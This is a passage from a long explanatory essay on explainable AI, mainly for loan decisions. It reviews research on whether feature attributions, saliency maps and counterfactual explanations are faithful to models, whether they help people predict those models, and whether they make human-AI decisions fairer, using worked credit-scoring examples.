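None of these explanations would answer the question that Goodman and Flaxman raised about minority applicants, because the answer requires data on many applicants, including their ethnicity. The Digital Omnibus allows banks to process such sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it does not require them to check for bias.

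The amended AI Act also lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain documentation about AI systems through market surveillance authorities. In a discrimination complaint, this documentation could be more useful than a better explanation to the applicant, if it includes results for different groups.

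## 2018 to 2026: tests of whether explanations inform people about the model

An explanation of a model's decision may be unfaithful to the model, or it may be faithful and still leave its reader unable to predict what the model would do in another case. Laws on explanation nonetheless assume that a bank can find out why its model rejected an applicant, and that the applicant will learn something from the answer. Researchers can study faithfulness by running computations on the model, but they need human participants to study what readers learn.

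### Randomizing the model

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the model's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that such a map can look convincing while hardly depending on the model.

Their test starts with a trained network and its map for a photograph. They replace the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backward, and draw the map again. The randomized network has lost everything it learned about birds, so a faithful map should change. If the map stays the same, it cannot help a developer find a fault in what the network learned.

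Gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed this test, as did GradCAM, which marks broader regions of the image. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradients, failed both on its own and combined with GradCAM. In both cases, the maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a photograph without using a trained model. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird", so people who judged these maps by eye were unlikely to notice the problem.

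Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the real image. The signs of its attributions show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, and they stopped matching the original signs almost as soon as the randomization began. But the bird's shape remained visible after several layers were randomized, so a person looking at the map could easily have missed the change.

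Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels. On handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label, although the network had learned no real connection between shapes and labels.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that these results depend on the images. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from those for a random one. A failed test is therefore a reason to distrust a method on similar images, but not to reject it everywhere. A method that passes may still be unfaithful, because its maps can change when the model changes and be wrong each time.

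### Explanations that disagree

Even for the four-parameter loan model, three common methods give the refused applicant different explanations. The gradient is each input's weight. "Gradient × input" multiplies that weight by the applicant's value for the input, and SHAP multiplies it by the difference between that value and the average applicant's.

| Input | Gradient | Gradient × input | SHAP |
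|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 0.5 | 20 | −5 |
| Debt ratio (%) | −0.8 | −24 | −8 |
| Years at address | 2 | 4 | −6 |

The gradient ranks years at the address as the most important input, while gradient × input ranks it as the least important. Income helps the applicant in two columns and hurts in the third. All three columns are correct because they measure different things. A loan officer who sees only a ranked bar chart would not know which measure it shows.

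Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and almost all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

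The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset came from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. For a neural network trained on these records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on the exact rank of fewer than one in ten of the top words. Results were less consistent for photographs. LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored large regions of an image, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

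Another 25 people, about half of them academics, saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose SHAP about two-thirds of the time when it was an option, compared with 7% for gradient × input. Some cited a method's theory or how recent it was, and others said that SHAP and LIME were the usual choice for tabular data. In about a third of the reasons, participants said that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky when the purpose is to find faults. A developer who expected asthma to raise the risk of dying from pneumonia might have rejected the one explanation that revealed the opposite pattern in Caruana's model.

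Krishna and colleagues also report that 12 of 14 practitioners (86%) resolved disagreements by personal rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them. Such a small sample is weak evidence about the profession. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. A bank would then have fewer contradictions to sort out, but agreement would not prove that the explanations were faithful, since several methods can share a mistake.

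### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether an attribution can show what would happen to a model's output if an input changed slightly. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function.

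The problem appears even with one input. Suppose a bank scores people only on their debt ratio, and the baseline is an average applicant with a ratio of 20% and a score of 50. A refused applicant has a ratio of 30% and a score of 40. Completeness requires the debt ratio's attribution to be 40 − 50 = −10, whatever the model does at other ratios. The table shows two models that fit both scores, each linear between the listed values.

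| Debt ratio | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 50 |
| 28% | 42 | 38 |
| 30% | 40 | 40 |
| 32% | 38 | 42 |

If the applicant cuts the debt ratio to 28%, the score rises by two points in model A and falls by two in model B. The attribution is −10 in both, so nobody could use it to tell which model the bank has.

The theorem extends this to models with many inputs under two assumptions. The baseline must include cases outside the range of changes in question, as 20% is outside the range from 28% to 32%. The bank's possible models must also be flexible enough to behave in either way near the applicant and bend as required elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do. Now take any rule for guessing the model's local behavior from the attribution. Let *p* be the rule's lowest chance of being right among models that behave like A near the applicant, and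 *q* its lowest chance among those that behave like B. The theorem states that

*p* + *q* ≤ 1

A coin toss, with *p* and *q* both at one half, does equally well.

This result concerns the worst case and does not cover models known to be linear. For the original loan model, anyone who knows the average debt ratio can recover the weight of −0.8 by dividing the attribution of −8 by the difference of 10 percentage points. Attributions might also be more informative for real neural networks than for model B, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. They tested whether attributions showed in which direction to change an input and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did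 well on images. The networks were fairly small, but nobody had designed them to defeat the methods, so the theorem seems to describe a practical problem.

Changing an input and running the model again is a more reliable way to find out what the change does, but it can take many runs. In one example with ten inputs and a limit on how steeply the output can change, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. A bank could run its model that many times, but an applicant has no access to it.

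*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model could treat other cases, beyond what the prediction itself reveals. The paper proves that gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and that SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. These methods become informative once the recipient knows that the model is simple enough, for example that the tree has only a few levels.

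Suppose the bank tells an applicant that a debt ratio of 17.5% would have brought approval. The applicant can conclude that 17% would also be enough if the bank adds that a lower debt ratio never reduces the score, but not if the model could be arbitrarily irregular. Günther and colleagues likewise suggest supplementing explanations with information about the model's stability.

### Conflicting measures of faithfulness

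In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (November 2026), Shanklin, Němeček and Biega showed that the formula used to measure faithfulness can affect which of two conflicting explanations is rated more faithful. The criteria they compare include "sufficiency", which measures whether the inputs named in an explanation are enough to produce the output, and "comprehensiveness", which measures whether the output changes when those inputs are removed.

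Suppose a bank deducts 10 points if an applicant has a low income, a high debt ratio or both, and another 4 points if the applicant has only recently moved to their current address. An applicant with all three problems loses 14 points. One explanation lists only the debt ratio, and another lists only the recent move.

| | Explanation: debt ratio | Explanation: time at address |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost if this were the only problem | 10 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
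| Points regained if only this problem disappeared | 0 | 4 |
| Better explanation by | sufficiency | comprehensiveness |

Removing the debt problem has no effect, because the low income still triggers the same deduction. Both criteria measure the model's behavior correctly, but they rank the explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third criterion, infidelity, which measures how well the attributions predict changes in the output. They argue that faithfulness is a general requirement that doesn't specify what an explanation claims. A developer or auditor has to decide what the explanation claims before choosing a criterion, and the choice depends on the explanation's purpose.

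Their example is a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices. It uses a version of the Shapley value to compare the applicant with an approved one. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 units to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 units each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

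Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that notices should always rank inputs by the effect of changing them one at a time. When two problems are each enough to trigger a penalty, that rule would give neither any weight. Researchers are now more precise about what each criterion tests, but they have no single score that a regulator could use to certify explanations as faithful.

### Rudin's alternative

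Rudin proposes using an interpretable model, so that nobody has to measure how well a separate explanation matches it. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. A list of three rules was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

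A short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff enter 1% of answers wrongly, more than half of all forms with 130 answers will contain an error. People can read the rules directly, too, instead of inferring them. The news organization ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS's scores using race among its inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other facts correlated with race, so the approximation may have been unfaithful.

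Rudin suggests a legal ban on using black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend because it would produce evidence about the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without assuming the answer.

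The usual reply is that interpretable models are hard to build. Rudin grants that they can require much more computation and expert time, and that many organizations lack the necessary staff. Pi (2023), in *Beyond XAI*, adds that developers may struggle to reduce complex data to a small set of meaningful inputs. Post-hoc methods avoid this work because developers can apply them to an existing model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) supports these methods but accepts Rudin's point about faithfulness, that the explanations only approximate a black box's reasoning. It also describes a "profound degree of pessimism" about such explanations in medicine and beyond.

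An interpretable model also shows only how that model works, and other models may be just as good. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) counts it as an advantage that many models are roughly equally accurate, since developers can look for an interpretable one among them. But this also makes it harder to know which inputs matter. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof, which a computer has checked, requires little more than the existence of equally good models that rely on different inputs. If income and savings rise and fall together, a bank may have one model that uses income and an equally good one that uses savings. A faithful ranking has to change when the bank switches models, so a ranking that stays the same will misdescribe one of them. The bank could avoid the conflict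 by not ranking the two inputs against each other.

### Can people predict the model?

Experiments can test whether interpretable models and explanations teach people anything. In one kind, the simulation test, people try to predict a model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two versions with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The tests used two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

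In the "forward" test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the "counterfactual" test, students saw a case with the model's output and predicted the model's output for a changed version of the case, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The model was wrong in half of the cases, so students could not do well just by giving the right answer to each case.

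The students tried LIME and four other kinds of explanation. "Anchor" gives a rule under which the output usually stays the same. "Prototype" shows a similar typical case, and "decision boundary" shows a series of edits that reverses the output. "Composite" combines LIME with these three. The table groups the same 2,166 responses once by type of data and once by type of test, and gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

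| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant, and both are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for LIME's gain runs from about 2 to 20 points. With 20 comparisons, about one significant result is expected by chance. The experiment was too small to show that the other explanations have no effect, but it gives little reason to assume they help.

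The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Composite explanations were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve the students' predictions. Overall, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better after seeing explanations they had rated highly.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested interpretable models with 3,800 people in four online experiments. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had help from a model with either two or eight inputs, and saw either its formula or only its prediction. The fifth had no model. All five groups saw the same apartments, and the four with a model saw the same predictions, so only the model's presentation could explain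 differences between those four.

Participants first guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the interpretable model, a formula with two inputs, guessed best, so they did learn how it behaved. They did not follow its predictions more closely than people who used the eight-input black box, although the model's estimates were better than their own.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who saw a formula were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who saw only the prediction. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices. In a later experiment, the difference essentially disappeared among participants who also saw a note that these apartments were unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people so much to take in that they overlooked the strange combination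 of rooms.

This result challenges the idea that an interpretable model's mistakes are easy to spot. Someone can correctly calculate what a formula adds for each bathroom without asking whether the formula suits a particular apartment. However, the participants were members of the public who had to judge one apartment after another. Developers with time to examine the formula might still find its faults more easily than those of a black box.

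Recent work often replaces the human participants with AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another's outputs with the help of explanations, and uses the predictor's success to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people. The paper cites earlier evidence that the two are correlated. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can bypass the explanations. For example, a capable model might work out the answer from the question alone, and its success would then be wrongly attributed to the explanation. These tests are inexpensive and can help researchers decide which explanations to try on people. They do not change the conclusions of the earlier experiments, because they do not measure what a person learned.

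### What developers and lay users can learn

An attribution can be useful to developers even if it is unreliable, because they can treat it as a clue and check it. A developer who sees the debt ratio's attribution of −10 in model B can plot the score for a range of debt ratios and find that it rises between 28% and 32%, which probably indicates a fault in the model or its training data. Even Rudin grants that explanations can help in this way. One neural network for reading X-rays had learned to rely on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine, and Rudin thinks a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. Developers still have to choose a method that responds to changes in the model, and they should not stop looking for faults because an attribution seems reasonable.

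A lay user with the same attribution is in a worse position. The applicant might read −10 as advice to reduce the debt ratio, then pay off enough debt to reach 28% and lose two points. Making the attribution shorter or clearer would not help. The apartment experiments suggest that laypeople can learn to predict a model with two inputs, and that they may need a warning when a case is unusual. Neither the apartment experiments nor the student experiment tested people whom a model had turned down. It would be more useful to tell the applicant that a debt ratio of 20% would have brought a score of 50 and approval. That is true in both models, and the bank can confirm it by running its model once.

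## 2018 to 2026: tests of whether explanations make decisions fairer

An explanation may help people understand a model better without making their decisions fairer. Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles that linked explainable AI to fairness and sorted the claims into seven types.

The broadest claim is that explanations help achieve fairness, with no mention of what kind of fairness or for whom. There is some sense in this, because people can rarely repair a fault they don't know about. But as Deck and colleagues point out, anyone with the outcomes can check whether approval rates are equal without an explanation, and people can understand a model fully and still consider it unfair. The other six claims are more specific, and fall into three groups:

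- Finding unfairness: explanations let people report whether a model meets a formal fairness condition, and trace where any unfairness comes from.
- Shaping people's judgments: explanations inform people's own views of what is fair, and make systems seem fairer.
- Correcting unfairness: explanations help developers reduce formal unfairness in a model, and help people bring decisions closer to their own idea of fairness.

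A bank could succeed at the first two without changing its decisions, which is the difference between Langer and colleagues' epistemic and substantial aims.

### Finding unfairness

The case for using explanations to report on fairness is that outcome figures alone don't show how a model works. A regulator who counts approvals can see that a bank lends to fewer women than men, but not whether the model uses sex as an input. An attribution can show whether it does, which in US lending could expose a breach of the law.

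People can be misled when they take a low attribution for group membership to mean that a model treats groups alike. Suppose a bank's applicants belong to two groups that differ only in how long they have lived at their address: seven years on average for group A and three for group B. The bank doesn't ask about group membership, so its attribution is zero. But each year at an address adds 2 points to an applicant's score, so group A's mean score is 2 × (7 − 3) = 8 points higher.

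That is enough to change decisions. If one person from each group has an income of 45,000, a debt ratio of 25% and their group's average time at an address, the person from group A scores 56.5 and gets the loan, while the person from group B scores 48.5 and doesn't. An auditor who looked only at the attribution for group membership would find nothing wrong. Deck and colleagues report that some researchers have nonetheless treated a low attribution for a protected attribute as a guarantee of equal approval rates. They add that LIME and SHAP, the most popular methods, do not account for such correlations between inputs.

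A high attribution is also hard to interpret. Suppose the bank decides that time at an address is a poor guide to reliability in group B, and adds 8 points to the score of everyone in that group, which makes the two groups' mean scores equal. If the groups are the same size, the SHAP attributions for group membership are +4 for members of group B and −4 for members of group A. Anyone who judged the two models by this attribution alone would prefer the original, even though its mean scores differ by 8 points.

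Whether the adjusted model is fairer is a moral and legal question that the attribution can't answer. Deck and colleagues argue that using a protected attribute is sometimes justified. For example, students with more money can prepare for a standardized test and retake it, so the same score may predict different college results in different groups. They say the opposite view, that a fair model ignores protected attributes, assumes that differences between groups come from personal choices and not from injustice. That seems a little hasty, since someone could accept that injustice caused the differences and still object to a bank that scores people by ethnicity.

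Another claim is that explanations can trace unfairness to its sources. Some methods take a gap between two groups and divide it among the inputs. For the original loan model, such a method should assign all 8 points of the gap to time at an address. The bank would then know which input to reconsider, if it had data on who belongs to which group.

Other methods look for individual cases of discrimination by changing a person's protected attribute, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the decision changes. The loan model passes this test for every applicant, because a member of group B who has lived somewhere for three years would get the same score as an otherwise identical member of group A. The test therefore relies on a definition of fairness under which the 8-point gap doesn't count. Deck and colleagues also cite Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's philosophical objection that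 many facts these methods treat as effects of a person's sex are part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. It is therefore doubtful whether one can change the sex in a record and leave the rest alone.

All of this assumes that the explanation is honest, but Deck and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations could be made to hide a model's bias.

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary people notice bias when an explanation is honest, comparing direct bias with bias through a proxy. They recruited people online, kept 350 who passed attention checks, and asked them to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The applications came from Prosper, a lending website, but the researchers added either the applicant's gender or a university, which served as a proxy for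 gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. They deliberately trained the models to be biased against women. Each participant saw ten applications, five from women and five from men, and the model predicted repayment for two of the women and three of the men.

Some participants also saw a bar chart of how each input had affected the prediction. When the chart included gender, they noticed the problem, and their agreement that the system was fair to both genders was 0.89 points lower on a five-point scale than among people without the chart. When the chart showed the university instead, it made no significant difference (+0.11).

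The participants' comments suggest why. People who saw no chart relied on their own impressions of a college. Some who saw a chart accepted the model's assessment, and wrote that applicants from women's colleges hadn't gone to "a good college". The researchers had chosen colleges with similar rankings, so the chart gave these participants a false reason for a biased prediction. One participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college and worried about discrimination, but didn't know how to find it in the charts.

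After the first ten applications, the researchers told everyone that the model had predicted repayment for women at about 65% of the rate for men. Some participants in the university version also learned which colleges mostly women attended. When these participants had both facts and the chart, their fairness ratings fell by 0.66 points. So people could recognize proxy bias once the researchers had identified it for them.

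### Shaping people's judgments

The best argument that explanations inform people's judgments of fairness is that someone who knows which facts a bank considered can compare them with their own standards. For example, an applicant can't object to the bank considering how long they have lived at their address unless they know that it does.

The main objection is that affected people have to rely on whatever information the company selects. That information also covers only part of what makes a procedure fair. Deck and colleagues cite six conditions from the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, which include consistency, accuracy, suppression of bias and a way to correct mistakes. A list of attributions may help someone judge whether a bank suppresses bias, but it doesn't provide a way to appeal the bank's decision.

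Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested how different explanations affect such judgments. They wrote stories about people whom a computer had refused a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, moved off an overbooked flight, or locked out of their bank account. The stories came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- input influence, a feature attribution
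- sensitivity, a counterfactual for each fact
- case-based, a similar person from the past
- demographic, statistics about people of the same age, gender or occupation

In one story, a driver called Sarah didn't qualify for the cheapest insurance. The case-based explanation described Claire, an earlier customer with a similar record, who had an accident the following year.

The researchers first interviewed 19 people in a British city as they read the stories. Several objected to judging individuals by statistics at all, including the one who complained about "reducing a human being to a percentage". Participants responded similarly to case-based explanations, since one person's failure doesn't mean that another will fail. They were more willing to accept a refusal if the explanation included something the person could have done, such as asking for a smaller loan. One said a demographic explanation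 "gives you nothing". Nearly everyone found the airline's decisions very unfair whatever the explanation, so the researchers dropped that story from the later studies.

They then ran two online experiments. In the first, 325 people each saw one kind of explanation, or none, for 12 cases. They rated whether they understood the process, whether it was fair and whether the person deserved the result. The cases themselves affected the ratings so much that they obscured any effect of the explanations. In the second, 65 people saw the same person turned down by four lenders or insurers, each with a different kind of explanation, and the kind of explanation did affect the ratings.

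The first experiment is closer to what happens to most applicants, who get one letter from one bank and have nothing to compare it with. For them, the bank's decision may matter more than how the bank explains it. But each group had only 65 people, so the experiment could have missed small effects. The participants were also judging fictional people's cases, and someone who has just been denied a loan may read the letter differently.

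*Explaining Models* (2019), a later experiment by Dodge, Liao and colleagues, used the same four kinds of explanation. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, it found that explanations of single cases, such as the outcome for a similar person, helped people see that a model treated some cases less fairly than others. Descriptions of how each input influenced the model made people more confident that they understood it and made it seem fairer. A company's choice between the two would therefore depend on whether it wanted its customers to report problems or to feel well treated.

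This conflict is the main difficulty with the claim that explanations make systems seem fairer. The claim has some support, since Deck and colleagues cite evidence that people feel better informed when an automated system explains its decisions, in some cases better than when a human decision-maker does. Giving people reasons is a form of respect, which they may value even when the decision goes against them. But an explanation can also reveal something they object to, so it could raise or lower perceived fairness overall. In one study that the survey cites, whether the decision was favorable mattered most, and people tended to consider unfavorable decisions unfair with or without an explanation.

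It is also unclear why anyone but the company should want higher fairness ratings for their own sake. Deck and colleagues propose aiming instead for appropriate perceptions, where people consider a system fair if and only if it is. By that standard, the gender chart in the loan experiment succeeded because it lowered the ratings.

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) shows how much perceptions can differ from outcomes. In its experiment, 600 participants each read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a recommendation from an AI system every time. One group saw no explanations. For the other two, LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the recommendation. One of these groups saw words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other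 saw words related to gender, such as "husband" and "wife", because its recommendations came from a second model trained on such words.

The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so everyone got identical recommendations. The average fairness rating was 3.53 out of 5 among people who saw job words and 2.54 among people who saw gendered words. The participants were rating the models' methods, and it is reasonable to dislike a method that infers someone's job from the word "wife". But because the recommendations were the same, the higher rating doesn't mean they were less biased. The group without explanations did not rate fairness, so the experiment can't show whether the job words raised the ratings or the gendered words lowered them.

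### Correcting unfairness

The best argument that explanations help reduce formal unfairness is that developers can act on what they learn from them. Some methods use attributions to find a model's reliance on a protected attribute, then remove that input or penalize the model during training for using it.

The objection follows from the example of the two groups. The bank could not close the 8-point gap by removing group membership from the loan model, because it was never an input. Removing years at an address would close the gap, but the bank would lose any information that input provides about repayment and would have to decide whether closing the gap was worth that loss. Such corrections can even do harm. Deck and colleagues give the example of hate speech, which uses different language against different groups. A detector that has to ignore those differences may learn mainly the patterns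 that fit the majority.

The last of the seven claims concerns people who use a model's output and can overrule it. A loan officer may know why an applicant has moved often, and may have a sense of fairness that nobody has written as a formula. If the explanation shows that the model penalized the moves, the officer can make an exception. European law relies on this kind of human safeguard. But officers may approve whatever the model recommends, so that their presence only makes the process look responsible. To prevent this, an explanation has to help them find the decisions that need changing.

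In the loan experiment, it had the opposite effect. The table shows the effect of adding the chart, before participants learned that the model was biased. "Approved" means a participant predicted the loan would be repaid.

| | Gender shown | University shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | **−0.89** | +0.11 |
| Women approved (percentage points) | **−13** | **−7** |
| Men approved (percentage points) | −4 | 0 |
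| Women's approval rate divided by men's | **−0.13** | **−0.10** |

The results in bold are statistically significant. In the gender version, people who saw the chart were more aware that the model was unfair, but their own decisions were less fair to women. Some wrote that they had tried to ignore gender. Goyal and colleagues suggest that others may have seen the chart as a justification for agreeing with the model. They also cite a 2023 experiment on rental housing by Wang, Liang and Yin, in which explanations led people to make more unfair decisions even after the AI had stopped helping them.

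The charts also raised accuracy, by an estimated 4 points in the gender version and 2 in the university version. But the researchers had assigned genders so that women in the data repaid less often, so participants could become more accurate by adopting the model's bias. A bank that tested the charts only for accuracy would therefore have kept them despite the bias. Real lending records may contain similar patterns for historical reasons.

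Telling people about the bias helped those who had the chart. In the university version, the ratio of women's to men's approval rates rose by 0.10 after participants learned of the bias, and by 0.16 if they also learned which colleges were women's colleges. Everyone received this information halfway through, so practice could explain some of the increase. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the ratio didn't change significantly among people without the chart, who had practiced just as much.

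But the information mostly offset the chart's harm to fairness. People who had both the chart and the information made decisions about as fair as those of people who had neither, and the ratio differed by at most 0.03. Some participants were not persuaded at all, and one wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to". In every condition, people working with the model made fairer decisions than the model alone, but the explanations did not add to this improvement.

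The experiment with biographies seemed to have a different result. The AI's mistakes all followed stereotypes. It labeled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. Participants who saw no explanations mistook female professors for teachers in 41.3% of decisions, compared with 21.9% for male professors. This gap of 19.3 points fell to 9.7 among participants who saw gendered words, but grew among those who saw job words.

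However, the people who saw gendered words were no better at spotting mistakes. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job words and 58.0% with gendered words, and the differences were not significant. The gendered words changed how the errors were divided between women and men. Suppose participants judge ten female and ten male professors, and mistake four of the women and two of the men for teachers. If they later mistake three of each, the gap disappears, but they still make six mistakes.

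Participants who saw gendered words distrusted the AI more. According to Gallaga's University of Texas summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, they were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation than people who saw job words. They overrode correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, so their reliance on the AI was no more appropriate. Across both groups that saw explanations, people who gave the lowest fairness ratings had overridden 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. They rated fairness after finishing the task, so some may have called the AI unfair because they had so often disagreed with it.

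A smaller gap between women and men still has some value, because a female professor who misses fewer job advertisements benefits even if a male professor misses more. Some people would consider that a fairer way to share the errors. But the improvement depended on the AI making only stereotypical mistakes. If it had also labeled female teachers as professors, distrusting its stereotypical recommendations would not have helped people find those errors. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that this kind of explanation does not reliably make outcomes fairer. A company that switched its explanations from gendered words to job-related words would have got higher fairness ratings but a wider gap between women and men.

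Both experiments used explanations of a model's predictions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) instead explained the model's bias. They asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to decide whether to grant parole to people with criminal records. Half of the participants were Black and half white, with equal numbers of women and men. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with advice from an AI, and some with both advice and a chart showing how biased the AI was, which ethnic group the bias harmed, and how much each input contributed to it.

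The researchers simulated the AI and its bias, and generated the charts from random numbers, half showing high bias and half low. The advice recommended parole equally often for each group and was right half the time. Participants therefore could not make better decisions by working out which advice to discount. Any effect the charts had presumably came from making people more careful.

The researchers measured bias as the gap between a participant's results for different groups, such as the difference in accuracy between Black and white parole candidates. These gaps were clearly smaller with the charts than when people decided alone. Daish and colleagues call the improvement over balanced advice without a chart marginal in their abstract but significant in their conclusion. Overall accuracy was about 60% throughout.

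The comparison is flawed because participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the charts. When someone judges only four Black and four white candidates, one mistake changes the accuracy for one group by 25 percentage points. The study counted each person's gap as positive whichever group it favored, so accidental gaps could not cancel out. The last row of the table gives the average gap expected from unbiased people who are right 60% of the time.

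| | Alone | With advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy gap by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected by chance (points) | about 27 | about 19 | about 14 |

Chance alone would produce a decline of roughly the same size. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter, but that conclusion is hard to reconcile with these figures. For now, the study is weak evidence that the charts reduced bias. Repeating it with the same number of decisions in each condition would settle the question.

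The study gives some idea of the practical obstacles. After watching a video that explained how to read the chart, participants correctly identified the amount of bias it showed 65% of the time and the direction 60% of the time. They also rated the system less usable than advice alone, with average scores of 65 and 73 out of 100. Parole officers would have time to get used to the chart, but they would need a real measurement of the AI's bias to put in it.

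### Explanations that serve some groups worse

An explanation can itself be unfair if it is less accurate for some people than for others. Deck and colleagues consider this problem neglected and cite two 2022 papers on it, by Balagopalan and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues.

An average can hide the difference between groups. Suppose the bank explains its decisions with a simple rule that matches the model for 90% of applicants. Of every 1,000 applicants, 800 belong to group A and 200 to group B. If the rule matches the model for 760 applicants in group A (95%), it would match for only 140 in group B (70%). An applicant from group B would then be six times as likely to get a misleading explanation. Even if the bank approved both groups at the same rate, that applicant might spend a year correcting something that had not caused the refusal.

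The bank could find this out by checking the rule's accuracy separately for each group, though it would need to know which group each person belongs to. It could also avoid the problem by explaining the model's actual formula, which is the same for everyone.

Even a completely faithful explanation may be less useful to one group. Suppose two applicants each have an income of 36,000 and a debt ratio of 30%. One has lived at the same address for seven years, the average for group A, and scores 48. The other has lived at the same address for three years, the average for group B, and scores 40. The bank refuses both and truthfully tells them what income would have been enough. The first applicant needed 40,000, which a modest raise might achieve, while the second needed 56,000.

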